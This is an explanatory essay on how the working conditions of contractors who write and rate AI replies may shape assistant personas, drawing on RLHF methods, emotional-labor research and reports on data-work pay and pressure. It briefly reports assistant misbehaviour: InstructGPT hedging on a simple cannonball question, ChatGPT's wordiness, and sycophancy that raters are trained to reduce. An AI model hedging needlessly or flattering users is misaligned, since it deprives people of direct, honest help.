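# How the working conditions of demonstration writers shape the personas AI models learn

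## How an AI assistant gets its manner of speaking

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Their developers train them further to answer requests, partly by paying contractors to write examples of good replies for the model to imitate and to judge which of several replies is better. These examples and judgments partly shape how an assistant speaks, including to someone in distress.

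Suppose a user writes that her father died on Sunday, that the airline refuses to move her flight, and that she has had enough of talking to machines. A contractor working from home has to write the assistant's reply. The project's guideline requires him to acknowledge her feelings first, stay warm and calm, and never sound defensive. This is his thirtieth reply of the day, and he feels nothing in particular about this user, who may be fictional. He writes that he is so sorry for her loss and that her frustration is completely understandable before addressing the flight.

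The case is invented, but its parts are ordinary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example request from a person who tells a "very friendly" assistant about feeling down. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists "context-appropriate warmth" among the norms the company sets for its models. The contractor's guideline contains what research on service work calls a display rule, an employer's rule about which emotions a worker must show or hide. He obeys it by surface acting, or showing an emotion without feeling it, which is associated with burnout in service jobs. Whether any of this can affect the finished assistant depends on what each stage of training takes from the worker.

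### What the worker supplies at each stage

Developers usually train a model first on a vast amount of raw text and then on a far smaller set of example instructions and answers, as *FineInstructions* (2026) describes. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of books, web pages, code and forum threads. Contractors supply nothing at this stage, but it already matters for tone. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that good prediction requires some model of the people in the text, including their goals and writing styles. A pretrained model can also serve as a crude assistant if given the opening of a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant. So the model can probably produce a warm reply to the grieving traveler before contractors have written anything. Post-training, meaning all the training that follows, changes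 which manner the model uses when it writes as the assistant.

Post-training traditionally begins with demonstrations, which are examples of good assistant replies. A contractor writes a reply to a prompt, and the developer trains the model to predict that reply from the prompt. The contractor therefore decides whether the reply opens with condolences, how long any apology is, and which stock phrases appear. Training uses no other information about the contractor, so the model learns the same thing from a bored contractor and a moved one if they write the same reply to the same prompt. At this stage, strain on contractors can affect the model only by changing what they write.

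InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang and colleagues describe and a close relative of the first ChatGPT, was trained on demonstrations for 12,725 prompts. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the prompts, and customers submitted the rest. The contractors did less writing than these totals suggest, because the team built several training items from one instruction by sampling different worked examples for it. The replies were short, with a median of 18 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the contractors' prompts and 39 for the customers'. Few of them dealt with anything like grief. Ouyang and colleagues report that 0.9% of the demonstration prompts were flagged for sensitive content, though not every prompt went through every kind of annotation.

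After the imitation stage, the model writes several replies to one prompt, and a preference rater, a person paid to say which reply is better, compares them. Each recorded judgment is a preference label. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) excerpts a Guardian report in which a worker at GlobalLogic, a firm whose projects included Google's Gemini, described the task. She saw a prompt and two replies, chose the one that fitted the guidelines better, and rated it for violations. Raters also judge tone. When some of Google's contract raters worried about accuracy, the company told Fortune (2023) that they may have been training the model for tone, presentation and other attributes rather than accuracy. Google added that such ratings do not directly affect what its models write.

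In the method OpenAI published, the influence is indeed indirect. People cannot score every reply a model produces during training, so the developer trains a reward model, a separate model that learns from the preference labels to score replies in the raters' place. It gives each reply y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), and the gap between two numbers yields the predicted chance that a rater would prefer the first reply:

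P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scored reply has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If raters tend to prefer replies that open with a condolence, such replies get higher scores, whatever caused the preference.

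InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine replies for each of 33,207 training prompts. Four replies make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the rankings produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. The team dropped the ties and trained the reward model on the rest.

The last stage is optimization, and here the workers supply nothing new. OpenAI took 31,144 customer prompts without any human labels, let the model answer them, had the reward model score the answers, and adjusted the model toward higher scores. In simplified form, the quantity to maximize was

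r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model as it stood after imitating the demonstrations, and β sets the weight of the second term. That term lowers the total when the model strays from π₀. The demonstrations thus continue to shape the result after imitation has ended, because they fixed the point from which the penalty measures distance.

For the largest model, imitation and optimization together used less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3, the underlying model. Raters still preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time. A small amount of human work can change a model's behavior a great deal, so the conditions under which people do that work are at least worth examining.

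### The people behind InstructGPT, and the data since

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. To screen candidates, the researchers had them flag sensitive passages and rank model replies, then checked how often the candidates' judgments matched their own. Candidates also wrote replies to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. They were also asked about the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement and an average grade of 6. OpenAI therefore selected partly for tact in writing to people about difficult subjects.

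The contractors worked from written instructions that changed during the project, and they could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. When producing training data, they were to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness; for the final evaluations, this order was reversed. The evaluation instructions called for kindness, respect and consideration toward other people. Their rule of thumb for borderline cases modeled the assistant on a service worker: raters were to imagine a customer assistant helping them with the same task and choose the reply they would prefer to get.

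The only evidence of how the contractors felt about the job is an OpenAI survey that 19 of them answered. All 19 were glad to have done the task, 18 found it enjoyable and engaging, and 17 thought the pay was fair, while 6 found the work repetitive. Only about half the team took part, and they were answering their client, but nothing in the answers suggests a strained workforce. InstructGPT documents how workers' words and choices reach a model, but it gives no example of strain reaching a model in the same way.

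The workforce has since grown to at least hundreds of thousands of people worldwide, according to Business Insider, which interviewed more than 60 AI contractors in 2025. It described their job as rating replies, writing new ones and flagging harmful content. Some employers look specifically for people with writing experience. The advertisements in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* call for original, highly creative content and for checks on the clarity and natural flow of chatbot replies.

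Over the same years, developers have come to use far more AI-written training data. For the first ChatGPT, according to OpenAI (2022), trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's side of conversations and could draw on a model's suggestions as they composed the replies. *Grove MoE* (2025), citing the scarcity and cost of human data, describes a dataset that began with one to two million items of human annotation and open-source material and then grew substantially, with AI models writing candidate replies and another model checking them. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a small model whose pretraining text is entirely AI-written and already contains the behavior of an assistant, so the model needs no separate post-training stage.

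Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the training mix included data generated by other models. It lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as the work of its crowd workers, but not writing demonstrations. The list may be incomplete, but it is consistent with human work shifting from writing replies toward judging them.

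### The proposed chain

The idea that writers' working conditions shape an assistant's manner is a claim about five links in a row.

1. Conditions affect the writer. A tight quota, or a long run of distressed users under a rule to sound warm, leaves the person tired or detached.
2. The writer's state affects the text. The tired writer reaches for a stock condolence and skips the detail that would have shown attention to this particular user.
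3. The text survives review. Checkers and automatic filters let it pass, perhaps because it does obey the guideline.
4. Training generalizes it. The model acquires the habit as a trait of the assistant's persona, the character it enacts when it writes as the assistant, and carries it over to prompts unlike those in the demonstrations.
5. The assistant shows it. The habit is still there in the finished product, after later stages of training that might have removed it.

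Raters may also influence how an assistant speaks, because they may come to reward different replies when they are under strain. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe this hypothesis in detail, with definitions and five testable predictions, but they have not measured the effect.

No known study traces strain from the writers' job to the assistant. The evidence covers single links, and much of it comes from other occupations or from experiments on models. The conclusion follows only if every link holds. If each link had an illustrative 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold about 17% of the time. The assistant's wording can't establish the cause either. An assistant that offers everyone the same soft condolence may have learned it from exhausted writers, but a developer who asks for warmth in every reply could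 get much the same wording from rested ones.

### Identity, instructions and conditions

A contractor's work depends on who the person is, what the employer has told them to write, and the circumstances in which they write it. These influences are easy to confuse, but Ouyang and colleagues distinguish them when they discuss whose preferences InstructGPT had learned. They mention the contractors' backgrounds and beliefs, the researchers' instructions, and the fact that the contractors received those instructions "as a paid job".

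Identity is the most stable of these. Of the 19 contractors who answered OpenAI's questions about themselves, roughly three quarters were under 35 and about half described themselves as Southeast Asian. A different group might have preferred different replies. OpenAI tested this in part by training reward models on the choices of four fifths of its raters and using them to predict the choices of the rest. The models were 69.6% accurate for these raters, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels were in the training set, so most of what the models learned was common to the group. But everyone in the group worked on the same project for the same client, so the test cannot show what effect other working conditions would have had.

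Instructions to raters can affect how a model speaks even when the raters are not tired or underpaid. InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that the outcome could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model learned that preference from the ratings.

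Conditions include pace, pay, monitoring, breaks and what the person has had to read earlier in the shift. The question about strain is whether these conditions alone change the work, that is, whether the same person, following the same guideline, would write or choose differently after a worse week. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also distinguish these external conditions from the rater's state, meaning mood, attention and self-control at the time of judging. Two people may respond quite differently to the same quota.

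Actual cases can be hard to classify. OpenAI attributed the first ChatGPT's wordiness partly to its trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive. The trainers may have liked such answers themselves, or they may have been following instructions that emphasized thoroughness. They may also have been in a hurry and favored length because it is quicker to judge than substance, though this last explanation is conjecture. A display rule that requires warmth is both an instruction and a working condition. As an instruction, it directly adds warm words to the demonstrations. As a condition that a person must work under hundreds of times a week, it could affect the writing only through the person's fatigue.

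The data needed to tell such explanations apart are mostly missing. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the preference datasets that outsiders can analyze often include timestamps and sometimes rater IDs, but they usually don't record workload, breaks or what the rater had seen before.

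## What research on emotional labor and burnout has found

No known study has measured how demonstration writers manage their feelings at work. Researchers have studied required warmth in flight attendants, nurses, teachers, call-center agents and others who deal with the public. Most of that research builds on *The Managed Heart* (1983) by the sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild.

Hochschild studied how companies got flight attendants to be warm to passengers and bill collectors to be hard on debtors. She called the workers' effort emotional labor. *Emotional Labor at a Crossroads* (Grandey and Gabriel, 2015) quotes her definition: "the management of feeling to create a publicly observable facial and bodily display", sold for a wage. She used the term emotion work for the same effort when it is unpaid, as when people make it for a friend or a child.

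She used terms from the theater to describe the worker's options. In surface acting, a flight attendant facing an insulting passenger holds her smile while staying angry. In deep acting, she works on the anger itself, perhaps by telling herself that the man is frightened of flying, until she feels some of the sympathy she has to show. Airline trainers encouraged deep acting, for instance by asking attendants to think of the cabin as their own living room.

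Hochschild worried that emotional labor could tire workers and also estrange them from their own feelings. People use feelings to understand their situation, as when someone realizes from her anger that she is being treated badly. A flight attendant who suppresses or reworks her anger for years, because her smile is part of what the airline sells, may stop trusting that signal or lose track of which feelings are her own. In Hochschild's account, workers who identify wholeheartedly with the job risk burnout. Those who keep a distance from the role are less likely to burn out, but they may despise themselves as insincere or grow cynical about the performance. Later surveys link burnout to faking, which is the field's best-known finding and differs somewhat from what Hochschild, its founder, expected.

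### From feeling rules to questionnaires

Hochschild wrote about feeling rules, or norms about what a person ought to feel. Later researchers in organizational psychology mostly study display rules, which cover only what a worker shows. The content of a display rule seems to affect how workers follow it. According to Grandey and Gabriel, requirements to show positive emotion are associated mainly with deep acting, and requirements to hide negative emotion mainly with surface acting. In an experiment they describe, Trougakos and colleagues told people conducting polls on a campus to be either positive or neutral. Those told to stay neutral suppressed their feelings more. A guideline that tells a contractor to be warm and never to sound defensive contains both kinds of requirement.

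In 2000 the psychologist Alicia Grandey connected surface and deep acting to James Gross's theory of emotion regulation, which classifies attempts to control an emotion by when they occur. Early attempts change the situation, or how the person thinks about it, before the emotion has fully formed, while late attempts change only the expression of an emotion that is already there. Grandey treated deep acting as early regulation and surface acting as late regulation. *Moving emotional labor beyond surface and deep acting* (Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and Wax, 2012) sets out what this predicts about effort. Deep acting should take effort only until the feeling changes, whereas surface acting should take effort for the whole encounter because the person has to keep up the display.

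Sometimes a worker naturally feels the emotion the job requires. Diefendorff, Croyle and Gosserand showed in 2005 that answers about expressing naturally felt emotions form a dimension separate from both kinds of acting. The contractor in the invented case of the grieving traveler could have written the same condolence while feeling nothing, after pausing to imagine losing his own father, or because he was moved as soon as he read the prompt.

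Researchers usually learn which emotional labor strategies people use by asking them. The most widely used instruments include the Emotional Labour Scale, which Brotheridge and Lee published in 2003. It has 15 items (Saim and Jiang, *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, 2026) covering the frequency, intensity, variety and duration of emotional displays, as well as surface and deep acting. Typical surface acting items measure how often, on an average day, workers pretend to have emotions or hide their true feelings. Deep acting items cover efforts to feel the emotions the job calls for, and natural expression items cover whether the emotions shown to customers come naturally.

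Grandey and Gabriel object that many surface acting items in these scales also measure stress and bad moods, and that deep acting items also measure motivation. A low score on both is ambiguous too, since the person's feelings may fit the job or the person may have given up on the display rule. In a 2026 survey of psychiatric nurses, *The moderating effect of cognitive re-evaluation on the relationship between superficial performance and burnout*, nurses who reported more surface acting also reported more deep acting (a correlation of .64) and more natural expression (.54). If the scales cleanly separated faking from sincerity, the correlation between surface acting and natural expression should be low or negative. Some nurses may have had more emotional encounters of every kind, or some may have been more inclined to agree with any item on the questionnaire.

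### Burnout and its correlates

The standard measure of burnout is also a questionnaire, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson developed. Chen, Huang and Chu (2024), in *Relationships between emotional labor, job burnout, and emotional intelligence*, describe its three parts:

- **Emotional exhaustion** is the sense of having nothing left to give.
- **Depersonalization** is detachment from the people served, whom the worker may start to treat as an inconvenience.
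- **Personal accomplishment** is the sense of doing the job well, and here a low score indicates burnout.

The concept of exhaustion applies easily to contractors who write demonstrations, but depersonalization is harder to apply. It involves becoming detached from other people, and a demonstration writer may be answering a user invented by a colleague.

Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, have related these scores to acting strategies. *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (Hülsheger and Schewe, 2011) combined 494 correlations from 95 studies. Surface acting and emotion-rule dissonance, a mismatch between a worker's feelings and the display rules, had correlations of .39 to .48 with signs of impaired well-being, −.24 to −.40 with job attitudes such as satisfaction, and −.05 to −.20 with performance. Deep acting was only weakly related to strain.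 It correlated at .18 with emotional performance (how well a worker produces the required display) and at .37 with customer satisfaction.

Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues pooled 109 studies with 36,619 participants and reached similar results. The correlations in the table are corrected for measurement error.

| Outcome | Surface acting | Deep acting |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout overall | .40 | .02 |
| Emotional exhaustion | .38 | near 0 |
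| Detachment (depersonalization) | .48 | near 0 |
| Intention to quit | .23 | −.09 |
| Job performance | no reliable correlation | .12 |

A correlation of .40 is considerable for this kind of research, but it allows many exceptions. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of the workers who fake more than the median worker would also be more burned out than the median, and about 37% would be less burned out. If the two were unrelated, the split would be 50-50.

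The evidence does not show that display rules are harmful in themselves. Grandey and Gabriel find that jobs with high emotional requirements do not consistently help or harm well-being. In one line of studies, the same occupational ratings of these requirements were associated with both higher job satisfaction and higher burnout. In *Emotional labor and employee outcomes*, a larger and more recent meta-analysis of 545 correlations from 175 studies, Humphrey concludes that emotional labor can harm or benefit employees, depending on whether they use surface or deep acting.

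It is less clear why deep acting, which also takes effort, goes with so little burnout. In *Why do emotional labor strategies differentially predict exhaustion?*, Huppertz, Hülsheger and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that its benefits offset the strain. The effort is tiring, but the worker feels more authentic, and customers are friendlier to someone who seems to mean it, which makes up for some of the effort. If this is right, demonstration writers are in a worse position than waiters, because a contractor who works himself into real sympathy for the traveler makes the same effort but gets no friendly response. This is an inference from the theory, and no known study has tested it on writers.

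### What the correlations leave open about cause

In most of these studies, the same person reports on faking and burnout in one questionnaire, so someone having a bad month may give gloomier answers to both sets of questions. Stable personality could have the same effect. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues found a correlation of .36 between surface acting and negative affectivity, the tendency to experience unpleasant emotions. But Grandey and Gabriel report that the link between faking and burnout remains when researchers control for negative personality traits, and that studies measuring acting and strain at different times have found a link in the same direction.

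Burnout may also lead people to fake emotions. *Emotional Labor and Burnout among Teachers*, a review of research on schoolteachers, describes a study by Philipp and colleagues in which deep acting went with less exhaustion, but teachers who began to feel exhausted turned to surface acting. Deep acting requires some energy and goodwill, and a tired person may fall back on surface acting because it takes less effort. For demonstration writing, this direction is at least as important as the usual one, in which faking leads to burnout. It would mean that a worn-out contractor keeps writing warm sentences, but with less thought for the person addressed.

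Experiments offer firmer evidence about cause, but only over minutes or hours. In simulated call centers, hostile customers put participants in a worse mood and led them to do more surface and deep acting. Allison Gabriel had participants listen to recordings of a difficult call they had just taken and continuously rate their feelings and acting. When the customer turned rude, surface acting rose sharply and deep acting rose more slowly. Hopp and colleagues found that a requirement to be positive, combined with a rude customer, raised people's blood pressure and heart rate. These studies show that a display rule can cause strain when people have to follow it while being provoked. They don't show that months of such strain produce burnout, and a calm prompt containing a sad story is a much milder provocation than a shouting caller.

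Other laboratory studies found that people did worse on tasks requiring attention or decisions after suppressing their emotions. Psychologists often explained this by ego depletion, the theory that each act of self-control uses up part of a limited supply. The theory has since lost much of its credibility. In 2016, a project led by Martin Hagger tried to reproduce a basic depletion effect in 23 laboratories and found an effect close to zero. It is therefore risky to assume that a contractor who spends the morning hiding irritation will write carelessly in the afternoon, even if it seems plausible.

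The working conditions that accompany surface acting are better documented than its effects on the work. Wang, Seibert and Boles's 2011 meta-analysis, *Synthesizing What We Know and Looking Ahead*, found more surface acting among people with high job demands, frequent customer contact, little autonomy and little social support. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues found a correlation of .43 between surface acting and stress at work. Some features of a job also seem to reduce its effects. In studies that Grandey and Gabriel review, surface acting strained workers less when they had more autonomy, and hospital staff burned out less from it when they could be open about their feelings with one another. Financial incentives made it less dissatisfying, but it is unclear whether pay also protects against burnout. A contractor who works alone at home for an unnamed client could well lack both autonomy and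 colleagues to be open with.

### Whether the audience notices

A worker's strain can affect customers only if something about it reaches them, most simply if the worker's mood shows in their behavior. Grandey and Gabriel note that in early field research, observers coded how often service employees smiled and made eye contact, and the scores were unrelated to the moods the employees reported. Employees could evidently produce the required display whatever their mood.

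Customers may notice whether a worker's friendliness seems genuine, not just how often the worker smiles. Grandey, Fisk and colleagues (2005), in *Is "service with a smile" enough?*, showed people videos of a hotel check-in in which the clerk's friendliness looked either genuine or fake and the clerk handled the check-in either well or badly. The clerk came across as friendlier when the friendliness looked genuine, but this increased viewers' satisfaction only when the clerk also did the job well.

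In *Are All Smiles Created Equal?* (2006), Hennig-Thurau, Groth and colleagues put 223 consumers through a simulated service encounter with actors playing employees. The actors varied how much they smiled and whether they used surface or deep acting, in four combinations. The authenticity of the display affected customers' emotions, but the amount of smiling did not, although the researchers had expected customers to catch good feeling automatically from a smiling face. The customers' emotions in turn affected how they judged the service and their relationship with the provider.

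In both experiments, though, the researchers made the inauthentic performances differ from the authentic ones, whereas ordinary employees have good reason to hide their faking. Markus Groth, Thorsten Hennig-Thurau and Gianfranco Walsh addressed this in 2009 by surveying both the employees and the customers in 285 real service interactions. Employees reported how much surface and deep acting they had done, and customers judged the employee's strategy and rated the service. Deep acting improved the ratings because customers thought these employees cared more about serving them. According to Grandey and Gabriel's summary, surface acting hurt customers' judgments of the employee only when the customers correctly detected it.

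Customers don't always notice insincere warmth, and some employees are better at faking it than others. In a laboratory experiment and a field study by Chi and colleagues, deep acting improved tips and performance ratings, whereas the success of surface acting depended on how extraverted the employee was. Experiments outside the workplace even suggest that suppressing an emotion changes a person's visible expression more effectively than rethinking the situation does. Insincere warmth does seem to count against employees when customers see through it.

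All these audiences could see a face or hear a voice. A typed reply has no counterpart to a smile that doesn't reach the eyes or a cheerful phrase said in a flat tone.

### Scripts

Employers who want uniform friendliness often script it. Critics of service work have seen scripts as the extreme case of what Hochschild described, since the company dictates workers' words as well as their mood. Robin Leidner's *Fast Food, Fast Talk* (1993), based on fieldwork at McDonald's and Combined Insurance, gives a more mixed picture. McDonald's had divided counter service into a fixed sequence from the greeting to the thanks, and Combined Insurance had its agents memorize sales talks, along with gestures and jokes.

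Many workers did not resent these routines. At the counter, a script limited what a customer could demand, and a worker who was only saying the lines did not have to take an insult personally. The insurance agents' script also helped them control conversations with people who would rather not have let them in. Leidner argued that workers accept routines more readily when the routines give them some power over the people they serve. Scripts can thus provide some of the protection that Hochschild attributed to keeping a distance from the role.

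A script's protection is limited because it also removes discretion, and low autonomy is one of the conditions that Wang, Seibert and Boles found alongside surface acting. Customers may also notice the script. In a video experiment with hotel service, Liana Victorino and colleagues (2012) varied how closely employees kept to a script, and viewers could tell the difference. Detecting a script is different from detecting the employee's state of mind, since a rested employee reading prescribed lines can sound more mechanical than a tired one who is free to improvise.

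A stock phrase in a demonstration may also protect its writer, as scripts do. If a contractor opens every reply to a distressed user with the same words of sympathy, those words may satisfy reviewers and spare him from imagining a bereavement thirty times a day. The repetition would then be a sign that he is coping well, but the text would still be generic.

### Service by text

Customer service by chat and email is the closest work to demonstration writing that researchers have studied. The worker types replies to a stranger under rules about tone, and neither can see or hear the other. Ishii and Markman (2016), in *Online customer service and emotional labor*, surveyed 130 online customer service workers who dealt with people by phone, email and chat. The workers perceived the most emotional presence in phone conversations, less in email and least in chat, but emotional presence had little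 to do with how much they acted. Surface acting was linked to lower job satisfaction and more burnout among these workers too.

The result suggests that people can fake feelings in writing and that the usual correlation also holds outside face-to-face work. The survey is small and, like the larger ones, is limited by its reliance on what workers said about themselves at one point in time. The workers also handled phone calls, so their burnout can't be attributed to the writing. Ishii and Markman also found that workers who felt more emotional presence on the phone tended to be more satisfied and less burned out. Contact with a recognizable person may have been one of the job's rewards, which would fit the explanation of why deep acting does workers so little harm. Workers get less of that contact in chat, and almost none when responding to a prompt in a labeling tool.

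Researchers can now study such work through chat records as well as questionnaires, since every chat preserves what each side wrote. Rafaeli, Yom Tov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Digital Age Opportunities, Tools and New Insights* for using these digital traces to study emotion in service. The records show the emotion workers express, which surface acting scales don't, but researchers then have to infer what the workers feel.

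*Digital Emotional Labor* (Cheshin, Glikson and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of emotional labor in chat, based on observations of service centers and interviews with representatives and their managers. Emotions were still central to the work, but representatives felt them less intensely than research on spoken service would suggest. Working in text was easier in that they had time to use prewritten messages and revise replies before sending them. They could also express an emotion by typing a few words, without having to control their face or voice.

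The same conveniences made the messages less convincing. Expressing emotion became a more cognitive task, more like choosing suitable wording than managing a feeling, and the messages often sounded robotic. Some customers suspected that they were talking to a chatbot, so representatives had to work to show that they were people. Cheshin and colleagues conclude that surface and deep acting may not fully describe emotional labor in text, and they propose two further forms, robotic acting and rehumanization (the effort to appear human again).

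Their study is qualitative and does not estimate how common either form is or how it affects workers' health. But it suggests that generic warmth is weaker evidence of burnout than it might seem. If representatives sound robotic because sympathy is so easy to produce in text, ready-made messages and the low effort of typing "I completely understand" can make chat generically warm without anyone being burned out. The same could be true of demonstrations, whose writers also compose in text and can reuse a phrase that worked before.

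Rehumanization may have no equivalent in demonstration writing, or may even be reversed. Chat representatives who sound like machines have trouble with customers, which is one of the pressures that push them back toward specific, personal replies. A demonstration writer lacks that pressure because he is supposed to sound like an AI assistant, and nobody will ask whether he is real. He is also writing a part for someone else. The harm Hochschild described in flight attendants came from having to treat their own feelings as company property. The contractor's "I am so sorry for your loss" belongs to a character with another name, so it may be as easy to write as dialogue in a novel. It is unknown whether people who do this all day experience it as faking, and a standard surface acting scale would be a poor way to find out because its items are about the emotions one shows to customers.

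## The working conditions of people who write and rate assistant replies

Evidence about these jobs comes mostly from journalists, one union survey and workers' own accounts. No known study has used a representative sample. Contracts usually forbid workers to describe their projects, so many speak under pseudonyms. Workers with a grievance have more reason to take that risk than those who are content, so although the accounts are good evidence that certain conditions exist, they are a poor guide to how common those conditions are.

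They also describe different jobs. Only some data workers write the words that an assistant learns to imitate, and one of them may spend three hours writing an ideal reply. Another worker may spend five minutes comparing two replies, and a third may spend all day labeling descriptions of child abuse.

### Writing demonstrations

More than 30 people who produce training data spoke to the journalist Josh Dzieza for *You Could Be Next* (2026). Many had worked for Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to write and grade material for AI developers. Mercor says around 30,000 of them work on its platform each week. One worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, had moved from freelance journalism into content marketing, where she found that AI now did much of the writing. She answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. On her first project, hundreds of people invented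 prompts, wrote the ideal reply to each and listed the criteria that made it ideal. One task took several hours. Katya enjoyed the work and found the pay very good. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and canceled it a few days later.

A later project was nearly the same, except that her prompts now had to make the client's model fail. She had to do this harder task in the same time for $8 an hour less. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed told him that projects grew more demanding while the time per task shrank and the pay fell. Mercor dropped people who couldn't keep up and recruited others.

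Mercor also monitors its contractors through a program called Insightful. It logs their time to the second, records what they do on the computer and sends a query if they stop typing for a few minutes. Time it classes as unproductive can be deducted from their pay. Chris, who used to draft episodes of reality television, noticed that people who admitted exceeding the target time were sometimes gone the next day. He began switching the tracker off while he read instructions, and when he exceeded the target he kept working without pay.

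A retail expert's target dropped from eight hours a task to five and then to three and a half. She turned the tracker off too, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to help her devise difficult prompts, and had another chatbot make them sound more human. Data companies forbid using chatbots this way because they are selling human expertise, and they justify the monitoring partly as a way to catch it. The pressure to work faster seems to have led her to cheat.

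Conditions were much the same for a freelance editor who wrote demonstrations for a large data annotation company until September 2025. The editor's account, *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (The Spinoff, 2025), describes finding an image online, inventing questions about it and writing the ideal reply. A timer started when the task opened. Writers had up to three hours for tasks with several rounds of questions and could lose all their pay for a task if they ran out of time, so some searched for images beforehand, unpaid. The editor's team lead reluctantly reported that the company liked the quality of the work but not its speed, and nobody explained what speed the company wanted.

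The hourly rate fell in steps from $40 to $25, and dropped to about $14 after a set number of minutes on a task. The company had paid $350 for the first seven or eight hours of training, but later sessions, some of them hours long, were increasingly unpaid. The editor gave up late at night during one of these sessions, unable to keep reading the instructions.

Projects can end without warning even for the people who supervise them. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in *I Work in Hollywood* (2026), describes a project that was supposed to give her 20 hours a week for two months. She got 10 hours a week for two weeks, and the graduate in charge had not expected the project to end either. In a passage excerpted by Longreads (2026), she says she was hired for and fired from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor told her that it strives to give workers as much notice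 as possible when projects change.

The strain in these accounts comes from deadlines, falling pay and sudden dismissal. Mimi, another screenwriter, told Dzieza that she had screamed at her child while racing to finish tasks that appeared at seven in the evening, after five weeks of promises that the project was about to start. Little of the strain came from having to display feelings. The editor's prompts were about timelines, puzzles and royal family trees, which require little sympathy.

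### Rating replies

The most detailed figures come from the United States. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviews with 15 of them. The respondents' job titles included search quality rater, AI trainer, evaluator of language models and content writer, so the results cover more than preference rating.

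| Condition | Survey result |
|---|---|
| Pay | Median of $15 an hour, for 29 paid hours a week |
| Waiting for tasks | 66% wait at least three hours a week; 30% receive pay when there are no tasks |
| Time targets | 69% have them, and more than half of these say they are often too short for accurate work |
| Training | 26% receive no pay for training, and 53% none for qualifying tests |
| Standards | 14% find the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear |
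| Suspension | 31% have experienced one, and 88% of these went unpaid during it |
| Mental health | 62% say their employer offers no support |

The figures are best treated as rough estimates. The organizers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. Some of their percentages are also inconsistent. For example, they report the share of workers who had been suspended as both "nearly a quarter" and 31%.

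Unpaid waiting lowers the real wage. Someone who works 29 paid hours at $15 and waits another eight hours without pay earns $11.76 for each hour at the computer. According to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, many remote workers in Europe who help train language models also receive no pay for training, meetings or breaks. One man spent two hours preparing for a project that never took place.

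Time targets are the working condition most directly relevant to the quality of ratings. A former worker for Outlier, a platform for AI training, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that some tasks had a five-minute target for reading an essay-length text, grading it and writing feedback. On some projects, tasks that ran past their maximum time expired, and workers were paid nothing for them. Another contractor, who worked on Google projects through GlobalLogic, said that colleagues who pushed themselves to beat the targets eventually burned out. This is an impression of colleagues, not a measurement of burnout, but it concerns the pace of the work rather than its emotional content.

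The standards can be uncertain as well as strict. The Outlier worker, an expert in business, said that on some projects managers treated subjective judgments as objective. When a reviewer without that expertise marked the worker's answers down, managers sometimes advised doing more tasks to raise the average instead of appealing. A rater in this position gains more by doing more tasks and guessing what reviewers will accept than by defending a considered judgment.

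### Rules about warmth

Contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies work under explicit rules about tone. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes internal documents from an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real conversations with ChatGPT. Each contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques a set of replies. According to one instruction guide, an excellent reply meets the user's intent, gives accurate help and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less prone to flatter users and agree with them) and not to present itself as human.

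These contractors therefore have to reward warmth and penalize flattery, though the two can use the same words. "You were right to trust your instincts" may be kind to someone who has left a violent partner but dangerous to someone who has stopped taking medication. The right rating depends on the conversation, so contractors have to read it carefully to rate the reply well. The written summary probably helps, because it makes them pay some attention to the particular user before they start scoring. It would help less if they learned to write summaries as quickly and mechanically as they do everything else.

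Rules like this one probably share an origin with OpenAI's published norms. In its *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of its public rules for model behavior, OpenAI wrote that it intended researchers and data labelers to use the document as guidelines when creating training data. It added that parts of the draft came from documentation it had already used for that purpose. The contractors' "appropriately warm" also resembles the "context-appropriate warmth" that OpenAI listed among its norms in 2026, although this doesn't prove that one came from the other.

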